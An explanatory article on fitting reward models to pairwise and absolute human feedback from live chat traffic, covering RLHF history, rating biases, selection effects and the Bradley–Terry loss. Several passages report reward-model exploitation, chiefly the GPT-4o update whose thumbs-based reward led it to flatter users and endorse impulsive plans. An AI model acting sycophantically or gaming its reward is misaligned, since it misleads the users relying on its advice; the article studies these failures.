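# Training reward models from pairwise human preferences on live traffic

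## From user traffic to a reward model

A reward model scores a language model's answer with a single number, meant to track how much people would prefer that answer to others. Developers of chat assistants collect human judgements of many answers, fit a reward model to those judgements, and then train the assistant to give answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The users of an existing product can supply both requests to train on and judgements of the answers, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button.

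An assistant receives both easy and hard requests. One user asks how many kilometres there are in 26 miles. Another is in a dispute with a landlord who kept the deposit because of a stain that the tenant insists was there from the start. The prompt, x, is everything the assistant receives before it answers, including the user's last message, the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the results of any tools, such as a web search. A response, y, is one output of the assistant. A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. The policy, π(y | x), is the model seen as a probability distribution over those responses. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r(x, y).

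Most reward models are language models. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers usually take a language model that can already follow instructions and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the score. The training data are preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. Training adjusts the model until it tends to give the preferred response the higher score.

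In reinforcement learning, the policy then generates responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Lambert notes that in the standard set-up, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the response has no influence on the next prompt. In real conversations, a response can affect what the user says next. If the assistant asks the tenant for the date of the inventory, the tenant's reply depends on that question, but the reply falls outside the episode.

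A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. A developer can sample several responses to one prompt, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. The assistant can give the user that response immediately, though the others are generated and then discarded. Alternatively, the developer can collect the highest-scoring responses to many prompts and train the policy to imitate them, a method known as rejection sampling.

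### From behaviour clips to chat assistants

Much of this method dates from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a neural network to the choices and used its output as the reward. With 700 comparisons per task, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as agents that had the true reward. With 900 comparisons of their own, made in less than an hour, the researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no ready-made reward.

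Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The two clips in a pair generally started from different states, since the method did not assume that anyone could reset the simulation at will. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this makes a comparison harder to interpret. A robot that starts a clip upright has an easier task than one that starts on its back, just as a unit conversion is an easier request than a tenancy dispute. The method still worked on tasks where clips are short and the agent repeatedly visits similar states, but requests to a chat assistant vary much more.

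Work on summaries gave both candidates the same starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had hired labellers read a post from the website Reddit and choose the better of two summaries of it. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. Their reinforcement learning stage did not maximise the reward model's score alone but the quantity

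R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the new policy produces some summary ten times as often as the old one did, that summary loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23, from its reward. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores deserve little trust. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to the summaries that the Reddit authors had written in 61% of cases. A model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate those authors, managed 43%. Length accounts for part of such gains, because the models had learned to write longer summaries.

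OpenAI then applied the recipe to instructions of every kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, whose training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote model answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings.
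3. The team trained the policy against that reward model on 31,000 further prompts, which needed no human labels.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers can repeat the reward-model training and reinforcement learning steps, collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs each time, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

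That is a weakness because, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, a reward model learns from the early policy's responses, few of which are very good. As the policy improves, it produces responses of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores drift away from human preference. The paper describes the remedy as repeatedly collecting new outputs, annotating them and training a new reward model. Christiano and colleagues had already met an extreme case. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

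*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic made the refresh routine, in a process called iterated online RLHF. "Online" means that data collection continued during training, though the data came from crowdworkers rather than customers. The crowdworkers compared responses from the newest models, which added data at the upper end of the quality range, where the original dataset had little. They clearly preferred the resulting model to those trained on the fixed dataset, but not by the margin the reward models had predicted. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that this project and Meta's Llama 2 both typically repeated the cycle weekly.

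### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use preference training alongside other methods. Lambert distinguishes it from instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. In the example, a line of code can confirm that 26 miles is about 42 kilometres, but no comparable check exists for whether the advice to the tenant was sound, clear and suitably tactful, so developers still use preferences for requests of that kind. In several recent recipes, developers go on to train multiple specialist models and then distil them into one. The makers of the leading assistants do not publish their full recipes, so any account of current practice relies on open models and a few company reports.

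*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 successive versions of a model that plays chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After a release, the team samples the new conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, thins out near-duplicates and sends the rest to annotators, who rank alternative responses. The team then updates the reward model and trains the next version. It sends a random 10% of traffic to the new version and another 10% to the current one, typically for a week. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement, which was the team's declared goal. An assistant for tenants would need a different goal, since a user may well keep talking to it because the first answer didn't help.

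The Meta figures also show that a reward model can become outdated within a month. The September 2024 reward model agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the pairs from that month's logged conversations, but on only 57.2% of the pairs from October's, where guessing would give 50%. Adding October's data to its training raised agreement on the October pairs to 72.1%. Nie and colleagues had kept their annotation guidelines nearly constant, so the drop more likely came from changes in the conversations and responses than from changes in the instructions to annotators.

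### Whose requests and whose judgements

"Trained on user data" can describe very different arrangements. If the tenant's question is in the log, the developer may take only the question and generate new responses to it, so live traffic supplies only the prompt. The log may also contain the tenant's own judgement, in the form of a thumbs-down. Or a paid annotator may read the conversation weeks later, next to two candidate responses, and mark the better one. In that case, the prompt comes from live traffic and the judgement comes from someone who had no part in the dispute.

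InstructGPT belongs to the last kind. Most of its prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's Playground web page, where they repeatedly saw a notice that the company might train on their data. The team used no data from customers' production applications. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements, so, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which is some evidence that the result did not depend on a few individuals, but does not show whether the customers would have agreed.

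Prompts from recent traffic can improve a model even when the judgements stay the same and no user has rated anything. Meta's team trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In a randomised test on users, the newer prompts raised the depth of engagement (how much active users engaged) by 10.6% and its breadth (how regularly people engaged at all) by 1.6%.

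Users and annotators also know different things. The tenant knows what the lease said and may later learn whether the letter to the landlord worked. An annotator knows neither, but has written guidelines and can compare two responses side by side. Meta used annotators' choices as its main reward and users' own signals as a supplement, because the user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. It kept two of the user signals it tried: whether the user gave a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, models that predicted these signals ranked successive versions of the assistant much as the annotator-based reward model did. This is a weak test, however, because two models can rank versions alike and still score many individual responses differently.

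Users sometimes choose between two responses instead of judging one. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert shows a ChatGPT screen that asks the user to choose between side-by-side responses from different test models. He contrasts this with the up or down vote found in many products. He says nearly everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps scores for single responses as supplementary information. He lists as an open question whether labels from paid annotators carry over to the product's users.

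An ordinary log, though, consists mostly of single responses, some with a rating attached. In the example, it might contain a thumbs-up for the unit conversion and a thumbs-down for the tenancy advice. Training the assistant to produce more responses like the first and fewer like the second could be a mistake. The conversion was hard to get wrong, and the tenant may have been unhappy with the law rather than with the advice, which may even have been the best anyone could give. The useful comparison is between the advice the tenant received and other advice the same tenant could have received, but the log contains only the advice the tenant received.

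## Absolute ratings and what distorts them

An absolute rating is a judgement of one response on its own, such as a thumbs-up or a score from 1 to 5. A tenant may give legal advice a thumbs-down because the advice is poor, because they dislike the law it describes, or because they rarely approve of any response. A simple statistical model helps separate these explanations.

### A model of the thumbs-up

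Suppose user u receives response y to prompt x and gives a thumbs-up with probability p. The model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = q(x, y) + d(x) + ℓ(u).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of approval. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 2 to about 88% and −2 to about 12%. On the right, q(x, y) is the quality of the response relative to other responses to the same prompt, d(x) is the prompt difficulty and ℓ(u) is the user's leniency. Prompt difficulty covers whatever raises or lowers the ratings of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. Despite its name, d(x) is higher for easier prompts.

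Let d(x) be 2 for the unit conversion and −1.5 for the tenancy question, and let both users have a leniency of 0. An ordinary answer to the conversion, with a quality of 0, gets a thumbs-up 88% of the time. For excellent advice to the tenant, with a quality of 1, the log-odds of a thumbs-up are −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so it gets one only 38% of the time.

A reward model that learns to predict thumbs-ups therefore learns difficulty along with quality. This does harm when the model attributes part of d(x) to features of the response, such as its length or tone. Adding the same amount to every response to the tenant's question would do little harm, because the best advice would still get the highest score. The equation is a simplification, since a hard question may also widen the gap between good and bad responses, but it is enough to show the problem.

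### How difficulty can reverse a comparison

A hypothetical assistant answers in two styles, P and Q. The product uses P, which is careful, mostly for hard prompts and Q, which is brisk, mostly for easy ones. Each style receives 1,000 ratings.

| | Thumbs-ups on easy prompts | Thumbs-ups on hard prompts | All thumbs-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style P | 184 of 200 (92%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 544 of 1,000 (54.4%) |
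| Style Q | 704 of 800 (88%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 774 of 1,000 (77.4%) |

P does better than Q on both easy and hard prompts, yet Q leads by 23 percentage points overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The overall scores mainly reflect which style received more of the easy prompts. In log-odds, P's advantage is 0.45 on easy prompts and 0.42 on hard ones, so the additive model fits these figures closely. For either style, the log-odds are about 2.6 higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, a difference roughly six times the effect of style.

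Difficulty is a confounder here because it affects the rating and is also associated with which response the user received. If the product instead chose the style at random, and half of all prompts were easy, P would average 68.5% and Q 61.5%. Difficulty would still add noise, but it would favour neither style on average. With 1,000 ratings for each style, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 4.2 points, or 3.5 points if an analyst could first sort the prompts by difficulty. Collecting more ratings reduces that noise but not the confounding. A million ratings under the original allocation would still put Q ahead by the same 23 points, with a smaller margin of error.

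The association can arise without deliberate routing. A single model tends to write longer and more hedged responses to hard questions, where ratings are low anyway, so a reward model could learn that users dislike hedging.

For any one prompt, though, the model draws its response partly at random. If many users sent the same prompt, the response each one got would be unrelated to how hard their problem was or how generous they felt, and their ratings would compare the responses fairly. But the tenant's prompt probably occurs once in the log, with one response. The reward model therefore has to learn from other prompts that look similar, and if it groups prompts of different difficulty, the problem with P and Q recurs within each group.

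### Lenient and strict users

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) isolates the effect of leniency by studying a favourable case, in which all users agree on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes. Every item has a score between 0 and 1, every user has a threshold, and a user approves of an item exactly when its score exceeds their threshold.

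A user who approves or rejects items one at a time rates two items differently only if the user's threshold lies between their scores. If one piece of advice scores 0.70 and another 0.75, a user with a threshold of 0.5 approves both and a user with a threshold of 0.9 rejects both. When thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one user in 20 reveals which advice is better, though any user could say so immediately if shown the two side by side.

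Villemaud and colleagues proved that a nearly perfect ranking of n items needs a number of users proportional to n², because the platform does not know anyone's threshold in advance. Sorting the items by pairwise comparison takes a number of comparisons proportional to at most n log n. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 users against about 700 comparisons. With a number of users proportional to n, the platform can still produce a rough ranking that places each item within a fixed distance of its true rank on average. These results assume that the platform can choose which items each user rates. Chat users rate only responses to their own prompts, so chat logs are a less favourable source of ratings than the proof assumes.

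Real raters also differ in how they use a scale. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, and an annotator's score differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average. Some of that difference must come from how lenient each annotator is, and some from real disagreement about the response.

Like difficulty, leniency is noise only when it is unrelated to what the user receives. If a developer first releases a new version to enthusiasts who volunteered to try it, their lenient ratings will look like an improvement in the model.

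### Who rates, and when

Most users never click either button. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, say that the share of interactions with explicit feedback is often less than a few per cent, and that dissatisfied users are over-represented among those who give it. Statisticians call such ratings missing not at random, because the chance that a user leaves a rating depends on the satisfaction the rating is supposed to measure.

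Suppose a log of 10,000 responses contains 100 thumbs-ups and 200 thumbs-downs. If half the users were satisfied, then 2% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users clicked. If 90% were satisfied, then about 1.1% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users clicked. Both cases fit the counts exactly, so the log isn't enough to tell which is true.

The error can be large. Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco cite a deployment in which the estimated quality was 34% from uncorrected ratings and 83% after their correction. For both figures to hold, dissatisfied users would have to be more than nine times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. The 83% comes from their own earlier filing on the method, so it is not an independent check.

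Their correction estimates satisfaction within each topic and weights each estimate by the topic's share of all traffic instead of its share of ratings. The product's operator must also supply an assumption about how readily users respond. Morandi and Viswanathan tested the correction on a public dataset, where they used GPT-4's scores as the true values and simulated the users' feedback. The corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, while the plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43. Without the operator's assumption, their statistical models were off by 22 to 33 points, because several combinations of quality and response rate fitted the data equally well. How accurate an operator's assumption would be on real traffic remains untested.

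Some signals, such as copying an answer, record only approval, because no button marks an answer as not worth copying. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a copy as the product of the user's liking for the response and their inclination to act on it. People often copy factual answers they like but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it.

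This changes how to interpret a response that a user doesn't copy. Suppose 80% of users like a response, and those who dislike it never copy it. If users who like it copy it 90% of the time, there is only a 29% chance that a user who didn't copy it liked it. If they copy it 10% of the time, that chance rises to 78%. Treating every uncopied response as a failure would teach the reward model to score conversational responses below factual ones.

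ImplicitRM, the method Wang and colleagues propose, estimates both the chance that the user liked a response and the chance that the user would act. It uses the two estimates to decide how much to count a response as approved when the user took no action. They prove that the training objective is unbiased if these estimates give the correct probabilities. This condition is hard to meet on live traffic because different combinations of probabilities can produce the same rate of action. A copy rate of 10% could mean that 20% of users liked the response and half of them copied it, or that 80% liked it and one in eight copied it. The experiments used simulated actions on datasets where the true preferences were known, so they do not show how often the condition would hold in a product.

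### What Meta found in its user signals

In Meta's work on chat characters, Nie and colleagues trained classifiers on signals from real users. Each classifier took the conversation and the latest response and predicted whether the user would give a particular signal, such as a thumbs-up. A turn without the signal counted as a negative example, so silence and disapproval got the same label. The team concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and found four biases that a policy could exploit.

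Delayed feedback was one distortion. Users often gave no thumbs-up when the assistant asked an early clarifying question, then reacted to the concrete answer at the end, so the thumbs-up model favoured verbose responses over clarifying questions. In the tenancy case, asking for the date of the inventory may have made the final advice useful, but only the advice would get the thumbs-up.

Nie and colleagues also found an ending bias. Users typically gave a thumbs-up as the conversation closed, when flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. This resembles the example of P and Q. Users are more likely to give a thumbs-up at the end of a pleasant conversation whatever the assistant writes, but the model learns to score the pleasantries highly because they often appear there.

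The ratio of positive to negative labels varied widely between kinds of request, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict ratings fairly well by recognising the kind of request, without assessing the response.

The fourth bias was that the models gave too much weight to signs of satisfaction in earlier turns and too little to the latest response. A user who has already thanked the assistant twice is likely to give a thumbs-up even to a mediocre answer.

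Comparing two responses to the same prompt would largely remove the influence of topic and earlier mood, since these are the same for both responses. It may not remove the bias from delayed feedback, because a user who judges only the immediate result may still prefer a long answer to a clarifying question. Nie and colleagues do not quantify any of the four biases.

They eventually used the user-signal models only as additional scores when ranking candidates for rejection sampling. Another reason for caution was the failure of the twelfth version of their chat model. The reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, far above the usual 50–65%, but in the test on real users, depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. That failure involved over-optimising the reward in general, so it does not show how much damage comes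 from optimising for thumbs ratings alone.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI put thumbs data into a reward signal the year before Meta published its findings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and too readily endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

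The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change might have contributed to the shift towards sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophantic responses. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the shift, but it did not estimate how much the thumbs data contributed.

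Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests, where some users receive the new version and others the old, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the favourable user signals. It began to restore the previous version on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

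Prompt difficulty cannot explain this failure, because an A/B test with random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of prompts and users, and the update still did better. People apparently approved of the agreeable responses when they rated them. In the model above, flattery raised q(x, y) itself, at least as measured by thumbs. A tenant who reads that the landlord is bound to lose may click thumbs-up and only learn weeks later that this was wrong. People might well have preferred the flattering response in a side-by-side comparison made at the same moment too, and OpenAI lists such comparisons among the measures it uses in its A/B tests.

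### When ratings and rankings disagree

Scoring two responses separately may not show which one people prefer, though it would if they applied one standard throughout. Bansal and colleagues tested this with responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses and, independently, choices between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. Across 500 human comparisons, the preference implied by the scores matched the direct choice only 40.6% of the time.

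The figure of about 60% disagreement overstates how often people contradicted themselves. In 45% of comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. In 14.2%, the scores favoured one response and the direct choice favoured the other. These reversals still made up about a third of the comparisons in which both methods picked a winner, and random choices would have produced reversals in half of them.

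Ordinary disagreement between people may account for much of the mismatch between scores and direct choices. Bansal and colleagues also compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side declared a tie. By the same measure, agreement between scores and direct choices was about 63%. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but changing the format seems to have altered the verdict about as much as changing the annotator would.

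The evaluation format also affected which reward model appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 Alpaca responses. Human judges then compared the selections with responses from an older OpenAI model. The comparison-trained model's selections won 45.1% of the time, the score-trained model's won 39.2%, and unselected Alpaca responses won 33.9%. When human judges gave scores instead, both reward models improved on plain Alpaca by about the same amount, with the score-trained model slightly ahead. Part of the comparison-trained model's apparent advantage therefore came from evaluating it with comparisons.

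### The case for ratings

Developers keep collecting ratings for practical reasons. A thumbs-up takes a second, barely interrupts the user, and requires only the response the user has already received. A product with millions of users can gather ratings on kinds of requests that no annotation team would think to cover.

Random assignment can also make comparisons of absolute ratings fair on average. When Meta assigns users at random to an old or a new version, prompt difficulty and leniency differ between the groups only by chance, so the difference in average ratings reflects the versions. This method evaluates a whole version but doesn't label each response. The comparison can still be biased if the new version asks more clarifying questions and users seldom rate those, because the two groups will then differ in which turns receive ratings, even though the users are comparable.

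An earlier argument for unpaired feedback came from Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, needs no separate reward model and trains the policy directly on responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Following the presentation in *DSTC* (2024), a paper on code generation, let s(x, y) = log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. The method gives each example a value of

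- λ_D σ(β(s(x, y) − z₀)) if the response is desirable,
- λ_U σ(β(z₀ − s(x, y))) if it is undesirable,

and trains the policy to increase the average value. Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply the value changes. The reference point z₀ is the policy's average divergence from its starting point. The weights λ_D and λ_U let the developer compensate for having far more labels of one sort than the other.

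Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, for models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, the method was competitive with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs. When they randomly discarded 90% of the desirable examples, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model could still match or exceed its DPO counterpart.

This shows that an algorithm can learn without pairs, but the setting was easier than live traffic. The labels came from splitting preference pairs, so each prompt originally had one desirable and one undesirable response. Discarding examples at random did not systematically change that balance. In a product log, easy prompts would supply most of the desirable labels, so the balance would depend on how difficult the prompt was.

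More recently, *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. To find more positive cases, *WILDREWARD* counted relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement. This choice is debatable, since users also ask follow-up questions when an answer leaves something out.

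A language model sorted the feedback into explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues reclassified about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because they closely resembled nearby messages with positive feedback, and dropped the other neutral cases. They also corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. That left about 186,000 examples, each with a label z from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

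The reward model learns three probabilities for each response: that its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

r(x, y) = 1 + P(z > 1) + P(z > 2) + P(z > 3).

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This technique, ordinal regression, uses the order of the labels without assuming that the steps between them are equal. It applies the same cut-offs to every user, so it relies on lenient and strict users averaging out. In line with this, models trained on the same number of examples did better when the examples came from ten times as many users.

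Peng and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with eight conventional reward models, some of them much larger, on tests of picking the best of several responses. Their model scored highest on RM-Bench Hard, where superficial style can mislead a reward model, with 69.7% against 62.8% for the next best. It also narrowly came first on a test of factual correctness. On the other five measures it trailed the best conventional model, scoring 86.0% against 95.1% on RewardBench, for example.

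The 572 corrected refusal labels, out of 186,000 labels in total, shifted the balance between refusing and helping. When a request was sensitive, the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version preferred a proper refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and only 28.5% without them. But its accuracy in choosing a helpful response to a harmless request was 72.0% with the corrections and 97.0% without them. This suggests that unjustified complaints in a log can have large effects even when they are rare.

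Peng and colleagues also tested how well their model could separate responses that users had received well from those they had received badly, across 948 different conversations. It did much better than reward models trained on pairs. However, the test labels came from the same kind of pipeline as the model's training data. A model could also gain an advantage on this test by recognising difficult requests that usually end in complaints, without judging the quality of the response.

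Finally, the team used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The policy therefore still learned from pairs, although the feedback had come from single responses. Its average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the pairs.

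## The Bradley–Terry objective

A preference pair records which of two responses a person chose, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of choosing one response over another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards, so a developer can search for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Ernst Zermelo had already applied the same formula to tournament results in the 1920s.

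### From noisy judgements to a probability

Suppose two pieces of advice to the tenant, y₁ and y₂, have utilities r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂). A judge perceives these utilities as r(x, y₁) + G₁ and r(x, y₂) + G₂, where G₁ and G₂ are independent random errors. The judge chooses the response with the higher perceived utility. If Δ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), the judge chooses y₁ whenever G₂ is less than G₁ + Δ.

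The Bradley–Terry model follows if both errors have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Such an error falls below any value t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). If G₁ happens to equal g, the judge therefore chooses y₁ with probability exp(−e^(−(g + Δ))). The values of g have density e^(−g) exp(−e^(−g)), and averaging over them gives

P(y₁ preferred) = ∫ e^(−g) exp(−e^(−g)(1 + e^(−Δ))) dg = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ).

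The last step substitutes t = e^(−g), which leaves the integral of a simple exponential. If the two pieces of advice have rewards of 1.1 and 0.5, the gap is 0.6 and the judge chooses y₁ with probability 0.646. A chess player rated about 104 Elo points above an opponent has the same expected score, because the Elo system uses the same curve in different units.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927 for comparing things such as weights and handwriting samples. His model assumes Gaussian errors, so the probability becomes Φ(Δ / (s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of each error. The two models' curves almost coincide once their scales match. With s√2 set to 1.7, a gap of Δ = 0.6 gives a probability of 0.638, compared with 0.646 under Bradley–Terry.

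The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models differ more when the two responses are very unequal. At a reward gap of 6, the judge picks the worse response about once in 400 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 5,000 under Thurstone's model, which assumes Gaussian errors. A careless click on an obvious pair would therefore distort a reward model much more if it were trained under Thurstone's assumption. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, say that Bradley–Terry's logistic form prevailed because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient.

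### What the model assumes about annotators

Early papers on RLHF adopted the formula without saying what would have to be true of annotators for it to hold. Sun and colleagues spell out three assumptions:

1. Every response to a given prompt has a fixed utility.
2. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and always chooses the response with the higher total. Chance enters only through the selection of the annotator.
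3. The difference between an annotator's biases towards the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, independently for every prompt and pair.

Independent Gumbel biases with a common scale satisfy the third assumption and keep the model consistent when annotators compare three responses. Comparisons that share a response also share its bias, so their bias differences are not independent and can sum to a logistic variable. The sum of two independent logistic variables would not be logistic.

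The logistic assumption is strong because it gives biases the same spread on every prompt. Annotators probably differ little over a unit conversion but a lot over how firmly a tenant should write to a landlord. The model cannot represent this difference in spread, so it treats stronger agreement as a larger difference in reward. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since an annotator who likes short answers applies that preference to every pair. The model also assigns each response a single utility, which rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

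Sun and colleagues point out that the same formula also follows if individual judges are inconsistent. A probability of 0.646 could mean that 64.6% of people would always choose y₁, or that each person would choose it 64.6% of the time. One label per pair is not enough to distinguish these cases, but the difference matters for a product. If the disagreement is between people, an assistant that always gives y₁ will consistently give about 35% of its users the response they like less.

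### The loss and one update

Let y⁺ be the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the reward model under which the recorded choices are most probable. That means minimising the average, over all pairs, of the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Lambert notes that maximising the average probability of the choices would be a different objective. A reward model that assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to two recorded choices has the same average probability as one that assigns 0.5 to both, but its average loss is 2.31, compared with 0.69 for the other model, because the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes. Some papers write the same loss as log(1 + e^(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺))).

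With Δ now standing for the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's, the gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ is

∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) [∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻)].

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) scales the update and equals the probability the reward model assigned to the annotator making the opposite choice.

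For the two pieces of advice with rewards of 1.1 and 0.5, if the annotator chooses the one with the higher reward, the loss is 0.437 and the size of the gradient with respect to the reward gap is 0.354. If the annotator chooses the other, the loss is 1.037 and the gradient size is 0.646.

Suppose training could change the two rewards directly, with a step size of 0.1. After the expected choice, the higher reward would rise by 0.035 and the lower would fall by the same amount, widening the gap to 0.67 and raising the predicted probability to 0.662. After the unexpected choice, each would move 0.065 in the opposite direction, narrowing the gap to 0.47 and lowering the probability to 0.616. In practice, the step changes the network's weights, so it also shifts the scores of other responses, including those to other prompts.

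If many annotators judged this pair and 64.6% of them chose the advice with the higher reward, the updates would cancel on average and the gap would stay at 0.6. If 80% chose it, the gap would settle at log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. If all of them chose it, no finite gap would minimize the loss. The gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer one response, not how much the difference matters. Annotators may all mark down a letter with a spelling mistake and split 60–40 over one that omits a deadline, though the deadline matters far more to the tenant.

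Some annotation forms also record how strong a preference is, but the basic loss does not use this information. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin m from Δ inside the loss. Lambert gives the example of responses scored 5 and 2, for a margin of 3. With a reward gap of 0.6, this margin would raise the gradient size from 0.354 to 0.917, so training would push for a much wider gap. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin because its improvements were diminishing.

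In their experiments with robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless labels by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random, since people make some mistakes however obvious the comparison. The predicted probability becomes 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, which never falls below 5%. When a label contradicts a gap of 6, this adjustment reduces the size of the loss gradient from almost 1 to about 0.04, so the label has little effect on the reward model.

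### Learning from responses compared only once

A ranking system can estimate a separate score for each chess player or chatbot because each one meets many opponents. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of anonymous chatbots, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models by 2024. Sun and colleagues put the average at over 26,000 comparisons per model. Estimating N scores from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

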